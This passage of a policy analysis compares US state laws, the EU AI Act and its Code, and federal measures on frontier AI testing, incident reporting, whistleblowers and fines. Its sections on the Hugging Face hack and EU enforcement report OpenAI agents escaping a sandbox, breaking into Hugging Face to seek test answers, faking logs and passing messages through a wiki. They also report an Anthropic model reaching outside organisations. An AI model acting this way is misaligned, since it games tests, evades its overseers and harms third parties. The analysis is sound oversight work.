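None of the texts covered here sets the minimum testing period that Shevlane and colleagues suggested. The Code's figure of 20 business days for evaluators is only an example. The Code also requires signatories to confirm their frameworks two weeks before release, but that rule doesn't cover testing. The state laws would allow a developer to finish testing, publish its report and release the model on the same day.

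The argument for a fixed minimum waiting period before release is mostly about competition. A company that gives evaluators four weeks may lose customers to a rival that gives them four days, but this disadvantage disappears if both must wait four weeks. However, a waiting period doesn't ensure that any testing happens. Under a 20-day rule, a developer could leave the model untested or give it to evaluators on day 19. The rule would therefore have to count the days evaluators have access to the model, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

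### California's SB 27

A California bill may impose a waiting period at an earlier stage, before a developer uses a new model for AI research. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), companies would have to wait before using new models internally to train others, and could devote only a limited share of their computing power to self-improvement. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, but did not name them.

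Accounts of the bill differ on whether the wait is automatic. That report describes it as a standing limit that the Office of Emergency Services would review every quarter. Mowshowitz, who read the bill, also lists a delay before new models can do AI research. But according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the office could delay internal use once certain findings show that AI is advancing dangerously fast. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to consider less burdensome options.

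An automatic wait would give evaluators time with every new model before the company used it to help develop the next one. A delay that depends on findings could easily come too late, because a company can start using a model within hours of finishing it, while an agency needs weeks to gather evidence and justify a decision. The power to delay would still be useful against a trend that develops over several models.

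SB 27 would impose a delay between the end of training and release, a period the other laws don't cover. AB 1, introduced the same day, would instead require a risk assessment before internal use. An assessment is easier to defend because it delays a model only for as long as the work takes. SB 27's delay would apply even to a model that had passed every test. It could also slow safety research, which increasingly relies on the newest models, unless the final text exempts that research.

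Supporters answer that the bill is meant to slow the companies down. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Becker, as saying that "nobody has the time" for basic safety practices because companies fear falling behind. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but writes that he would not have done so a year earlier, because the state might apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that risk is worth taking because self-improving AI could be less than a year away. Another senator, Jerry McNerney, has gone further and proposed a temporary pause on all development of the technology. The legislature begins work on the bills in earnest on 4 January 2027.

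## What must be reported, and to whom

An agency can question or delay a risky model only if it knows what the developer has found. Every text since 2023 requires some reporting, but few adopt the original idea of making developers report bad test results promptly.

Shevlane and colleagues described four ways for developers to share their evaluation results. Developers could circulate a risk assessment before release so that others could criticise it, present findings to other scientists, and demonstrate dangerous behaviour to policymakers and the public. They could also report incidents, by which the paper meant sharing worrying test results, partly to keep others from training a model in the same risky way. In future, regulators might keep a list of banned training methods and add to it after an alarming report.

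Lawmakers kept the word "incident" but mostly use it for harm or events close to harm. Test results now reach governments and the public through other documents, most of which are due only when the developer releases the model.

### What governments receive in confidence

The Code's Model Report, which signatories send to the AI Office, is the fullest of these documents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer must explain how it ran and scored its tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of people and other versions of the model. The developer also outlines how it expects to build models over the next six months, including its use of other AI systems. It can redact only what national security law requires.

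The report must also contain five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let officials check whether the graders scored answers sensibly, which a summary would not. But five samples can easily miss uncommon behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a tenth of its runs, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the five shows it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 25 the chance rises to about 93 per cent. The developer must also include the transcripts that matter most for explaining a risk.

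California's nearest equivalent is the internal-use summary that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, which Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law doesn't specify what the summary must contain, so a page of general statements might be enough.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only staff with a specific need to know may see internal-use summaries. The law lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the Legislature and the governor, but the same clause does not mention the summaries, so the people writing the next law may never see them. New York's office can pass both kinds of document to other government bodies.

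### What the public can read

Developers must make their frameworks and transparency reports public. They can include the contents of a transparency report in a system card, a longer document that leading companies already published with new models, so the law largely required those companies to continue what they were doing. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the transparency report as summarising the model's capabilities, but the statute does not list capabilities among the report's contents.

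All three state laws let developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or the developer's own cybersecurity. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. But it doesn't have to send the original to the state, so officials normally read the same redacted text as everyone else.

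In Europe, signatories give the AI Office the full Model Report but publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. They don't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

Public reports are also hard to compare. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for a standard reporting format, warns that incomplete reports of safety tests leave outsiders with too little evidence to scrutinise claims about risk. Illinois requires large developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, but the Act does not specify any common fields, so the summaries may cover different things and remain hard to compare, even with software.

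### When harm becomes reportable

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

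New York's amended act and the Illinois Act copy this definition. The California duty applies mainly to physical harm, but deception can count without an injury, and so can property damage above $1 billion. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* leaves out these two cases when it describes the duty as applying only to physical harm.

None of the three laws would require a developer to report the theft of its model's weights if nobody had yet come to harm, even if a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of the most capable model in the world. A signatory of the Code would have five days to report it. Earlier American bills were also broader than the three laws. SB 1047 would have required a report of each "artificial intelligence safety incident", according to the California Legislature, and the definition included thefts that demonstrably increased the risk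 of critical harm. Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* describes a similar rule in the RAISE Act before its amendment.

| Text | What counts | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 (vetoed) | Events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | Attorney general | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm, or events that give demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of it | State authorities | 72 hours |
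| SB 53 | The four events above | Cal OES | 15 days |
| Amended RAISE Act | The same four | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same four | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| The Code | Serious harm, disrupted infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days |

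The Code sets a reporting deadline of two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. All three state laws have a separate 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which the developer must report to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

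The event that starts a reporting period can matter more than the period's length. Suppose a developer has strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 12 March. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief", so the report is due on 4 March. In California, the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a developer that treats confirmation as discovery has until 27 March.

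New York's act is unclear about when the reporting deadline starts. The sponsors' announcement, published by the New York State Senate, presents reasonable belief as the trigger. But the act sets the deadline at 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" 72 hours from reasonable belief, so a developer could argue that it may choose the later date. The new office can make rules and should settle this before the act takes effect in January 2027.

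The reports also differ in depth. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may add to this later but does not have to. A signatory of the Code must describe the harm, the chain of events and its response, then send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved. The signatory must file a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

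### A bad result that hurts nobody

Suppose a developer puts an unreleased model in a sealed copy of a company network to test whether the model can replicate itself. In six of 20 runs, the model copies its own weights to a second computer and starts running there. The engineers delete the copies, and nothing leaves the test network.

In 2023 this would have been a clear example of an incident. It is not one under the enacted state laws, because nobody has died or been injured and the model has not deceived anyone, nor is it a serious incident under the Code. People outside the company will hear of it only through the other channels, if at all.

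| Text | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Yes, since self-replication was on the list of results to report | No |
| EU AI Act, for a developer outside the Code | The AI Office, if it asks | No |
| The Code | The AI Office, in the Model Report | Perhaps, in a summary |
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 (vetoed) | The attorney general, through a statement on possible critical harms | No |
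| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No duty to send the result | No |
| Enacted state laws, large developer | The same public summary, and any internal-use summary that covers it | A summary at release, with redactions |
| Enacted state laws, smaller frontier developer | No | No |

None of these texts requires the developer to warn its competitors, although a rival may be about to train a similar model.

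If the result alarms the company so much that it never releases the model, it owes no transparency report, because only deployment triggers one, and no Model Report, because it has not put the model on the EU market. The states might still learn something from an internal-use summary, and the AI Office from the Model Report on a later model, but the most worrying results can end up being the least reported. Biden's order avoided this problem because it did not make reporting depend on release.

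Secrecy has some justification because publishing results can be hazardous, as Shevlane and colleagues had pointed out. They suggested that developers promptly tell each other about important alignment problems, describing the training only in general terms. For dangerous capabilities, a developer would report only that a model had passed a high threshold, and would wait until deployment to share more. This limited, practical proposal would have covered the six runs.

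### Protection for employees

If a company keeps a result to itself, outsiders may be able to learn about it only from an employee. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

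An evaluator who saw the six runs could use this protection if she thought the danger was serious enough. An engineer who worked on the training code but had no safety duties would be in a weaker position. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a violation of SB 53, but a dangerous result is not necessarily a violation. Neither could rely on SB 53's protection if she went to a journalist.

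The law is stronger once someone qualifies. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and share the reports each quarter with directors and officers who are not accused of wrongdoing. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. She can also recover her lawyers' fees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" seems too harsh a description of the protections for those who qualify, but the law covers too few people.

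Illinois's whistleblower protections closely follow California's, according to Wilson Sonsini, and Connecticut enacted comparable protections that began in October 2026. New York's amended act has no such protections, as Davis Polk notes, although the state's general labour law already protects employees who report serious dangers to public health or safety. Signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities in good faith, and must tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act.

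### The Hugging Face hack

The state definition of an incident faced its first major test in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the only service linking their closed environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might have the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to its models.

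Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the hack. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

KQED attributes this partly to the law's exception for evaluations, which is doubtful because the exception covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. METR's investigation also found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. Cal OES has a better argument if it means that the episode did not show a "materially increased" risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Even that is debatable, because an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three routes to catastrophe in the law's definition. The statute doesn't specify how large an increase is material.

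The hack fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach much more easily, though lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to models being tested. The Code also treats serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, as reasons to update a Model Report, so an accident at one company can require another to reconsider its assessment.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right, because the bill's reportable incidents included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of a developer's controls. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and the developer could have disputed whether the hack did.

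In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The amendment would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which had just happened, but it is poorly suited to other accidents that might follow. It would not cover the self-replicating model, and apparently would not cover another OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

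Nobody outside government can tell how many incident reports developers have filed in California. The reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) wrote that the Legislature and the governor would receive them, perhaps redacted, but the law allows Cal OES to share them without requiring it to. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first official summary as due on 1 January 2027 and shows none filed so far. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

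### Is this enough evidence for better rules?

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want disclosure first because early rules may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. California's experience in 2026 partly supports their view. After the hack, the state administration recommended baseline standards and independent testing, and legislators introduced stronger bills.

But the key evidence came from the victim's announcement, OpenAI's voluntary account and investigators whom OpenAI had given access on its own terms, not through SB 53's incident channel. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. A legislature needs that information to decide whether to regulate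 a company's response to accidents.

The official summary due in January may reveal little, because it will contain only "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. With so few frontier developers, almost any useful detail could identify one of them. If the summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether little went wrong or whether the definition of an incident excluded what did. New York and Illinois will at least require their agencies to add other relevant information and recommend changes to the law.

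People can learn from incident reports even when the reports are confidential. American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of near misses to NASA since the 1970s, and NASA publishes accounts with the names removed. These accounts are useful because they explain what happened and cover events that did not end in a crash. California's incident reports are also confidential, but a developer can describe an event in a few lines, and most near misses do not qualify as reportable incidents.

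Critics of the summaries therefore have the better argument about the present state laws, though not about disclosure in general. Even Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The simplest improvement would be to require large developers to tell the state, in confidence and within a fixed number of days, whenever a model crosses a danger threshold in their own framework, whether or not they plan to release it. Officials would then learn about the six runs while the model was still inside the company.

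## Regulators' powers and the first enforcement

A confidential report about a dangerous model is useful only if officials can understand it and act on it. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a supervisory authority that could demand information, inspect sites, require audits and penalise companies. They left open whether this should be a new agency or an existing one. To keep it independent of the industry, they suggested rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before working for a company they have regulated.

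The EU gave most of these powers to one body, while the American states divided them up or left them out.

| Place | Who supervises | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission, through its AI Office | Demand documents, test a model, order safeguards, restrict or recall a model, impose fines |
| California | Attorney general; Cal OES receives reports | Sue for penalties |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Make rules, register developers, charge them for the office's costs, seek penalties |
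| Illinois | Attorney general; emergency management agency receives reports | Sue for penalties |

### The AI Office

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the four articles of the Act that give it its powers. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. Under Article 92, it can test a model, or have others test it, and demand the access this requires. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

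If a developer reports that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen and the AI Office doubts it, the Office can ask for the test transcripts. If those seem inadequate, it can have biologists test the model. If the biologists get dangerous answers, the Commission would normally start a structured dialogue, in which the developer can promise better safeguards and the Commission can make the promise binding. If the dialogue fails, the Commission can order the safeguards itself or take the model off the EU market.

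The Commission can also fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model. Without these fines, a developer would do best to withhold damaging information.

None of the four articles provides for site inspections, but the AI Office is otherwise close to the supervisor that Anderljung and colleagues described. It is less clear whether the office has enough people. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises it on testing. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models.

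Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Tens of models are near or above the EU threshold, and testing even a few of them thoroughly would take a lot of work.

### State attorneys general and New York's new office

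In California, Cal OES collects the reports and the attorney general can sue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that SB 53 doesn't give the agency that oversees it broad power to make rules. Nobody in the state government can therefore issue a binding definition of "extensive" internal use or a "material" change to a framework, and developers will have to guess what these terms mean until a court decides. Illinois divides the work similarly, with private auditors supplying some of the expertise.

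California nearly had a specialised body. After Wiener gave up the Frontier Model Division, SB 1047 still included the Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve new compute thresholds, audit rules and guidance. The veto prevented the board's creation, and SB 53 did not include it.

New York's legislature put its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has regulated their cybersecurity for almost a decade. The department can make rules "as needed", so it could define the vague terms the state copied from California. Large developers must renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if ownership changes, and the department will publish a list of those that have filed. Developers pay proportional shares of the office's costs, so the office depends less on the state budget, and they can't withhold the money to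 punish it for being strict.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) as the body that will carry out the act. A spokesperson declined to say what action the state would take against companies that fail to register.

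Governor Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and public money, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. This could matter more than the portal, because a reviewer who can run tests is much more likely to notice a poor framework than one who can only read it. But the amended RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre their unreleased models, so it may have to test only models that any customer can buy.

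### Enforcement in Europe so far

In August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

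The Commission sent these safety questions to only some of the leading developers because it was already in close contact with others. It sent requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. Cornelißen notes that the date matters because Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it. A few days after the confirmation, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen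 considers a recall unlikely but now conceivable.

The Commission then turned to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October it sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. It wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

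Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. In early December the Commission was still studying the companies' replies and had taken no further step. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers research at all.

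Four months is a quick start for a new regulator, but the first major case may rest on the least certain part of the Act. If a court decided that models under test were exempt, OpenAI and Anthropic would avoid penalties for these breaches, and other developers would learn that the AI Office has no power over a model until it is on the market. A case about a model already on sale, such as one released after a poor evaluation, would be easier to win and would test the duties that apply to every developer.

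No penalty under California's SB 53 is publicly known. The most visible decision by a state agency there has been Cal OES's conclusion that the Hugging Face hack did not have to be reported. The main duties under the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

### Testing by governments

The American government tests models through a unit in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A good test result is less convincing if officials who want a company to succeed can also pressure the people testing its models.

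Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the lead role to other agencies. The order directed officials to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

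This access is voluntary. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act to make companies report test results, but Trump's order names no statute requiring companies to take part, and section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that, before the order, some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

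The benchmark covers cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking might never be designated.

It is hard to judge how voluntary the system is in practice. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. He asks which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A company that sells to federal agencies may not feel free to refuse. If Conner is right, developers face some of the pressure of a licence without the published safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences to depend on.

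Any limit on sharing with foreign governments would affect Britain first. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 without a statute, has depended on companies agreeing to share their models. It has no legal power to insist if a developer offers too little time or withdraws. The EU is in a stronger position because the Commission can demand access under Article 92 and fine a company that refuses. According to Cornelißen, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September 2026 and is testing both.

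Voluntary testing can begin before legislators agree on a law, and companies may be more candid with testers who can't fine them. But the developers who most need outside testing have the least reason to volunteer for it.

### The federal challenge to state laws

Federal law can override, or "preempt", state law. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The administration's later National Policy Framework for AI also calls for preempting state laws, including those on AI development.

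A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The administration has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and no federal statute yet covers the testing of frontier models. The Justice Department has intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law concerns a very different subject, so a ruling may not settle much about safety frameworks.

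Unlike the president, Congress could override state AI laws. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that circulated in the House in June 2026, would override state laws on AI development for three years but leave states free to regulate deployment and use. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes this draft and a rival Senate bill.

The draft's distinction between development and deployment would divide the state laws awkwardly. The duty to publish a transparency report might survive, because it begins when a developer deploys a model. The rules on internal use and on protecting unreleased weights look like regulation of development. The framework covers both stages, so courts would have to decide which parts remained in force. If an override took effect in early 2027 and covered the Illinois audits, it would suspend them before the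 first was due.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed federal enforcement instead. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, introduced on 24 September 2026, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards. Penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day. The board would be the nearest American counterpart to the expert supervisor described in the 2023 paper. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October.

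New York can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and developers can then follow those instead. They must still send the state copies of their reports, and breaking the federal rule would also violate the state act. California has a similar provision. A weaker federal rule wouldn't qualify, so developers that want lighter reporting duties need Congress to override the state laws.

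One national law would be reasonable if it contained real duties, since models cross state borders and companies would have a single set of deadlines. The House draft would remove state rules for three years, and the most capable models will probably change more in that time than they have since 2023. A company could also meet a "minimally burdensome" standard without testing anything.

### Are the fines large enough?

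The table shows the highest penalty that a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face, and how long it would take to earn that much at about $55 million a day. The SB 1047 figure assumes a training run that used $1 billion of computing power.

| Text | Maximum penalty | Share of revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 (vetoed) | $100 million, then $300 million | 0.5%, then 1.5% | About 2 days, then 5½ days |
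| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | 0.05%, then 0.15% | About 4 hours, then 13 hours |
| Schatz–Warner bill, one violation lasting 30 days | $7.5 million | 0.04% | About 3 hours |
| Amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.005%, then 0.015% | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |

California would have to prove 600 violations to reach the European maximum. New York or Illinois would need 201, because later violations cost more.

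A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of having to pay, F is the fine and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose the developer could make an extra $50 million by skipping a promised test and releasing its model a month early. A $600 million fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 8 per cent. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if paying were certain.

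The European figure is a maximum, though, and the Commission hasn't yet fined anyone under these rules, so the typical fine is unknown. If it were a tenth of the maximum, the developer would face $60 million, and the chance of paying would have to exceed 83 per cent.

The alternative maximum of €15 million exceeds 3 per cent of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30 per cent of it. The state laws exempt most companies of about that size from their heavier duties.

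Small fines can still have some effect through publicity. Anderljung and colleagues thought public announcements could be an important deterrent, but only in combination with other tools. The state penalties are too small to add much deterrence for the largest developers.

The power to restrict a model is a bigger threat to a developer than any of these fines. If our developer earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU and the Commission blocked all of those sales, the developer would lose $600 million in about 44 days and keep losing revenue until it fixed the problem. Unlike a fine, a restriction also protects people from the model. None of the three enacted state laws gives officials an express power to take a dangerous model off the market.
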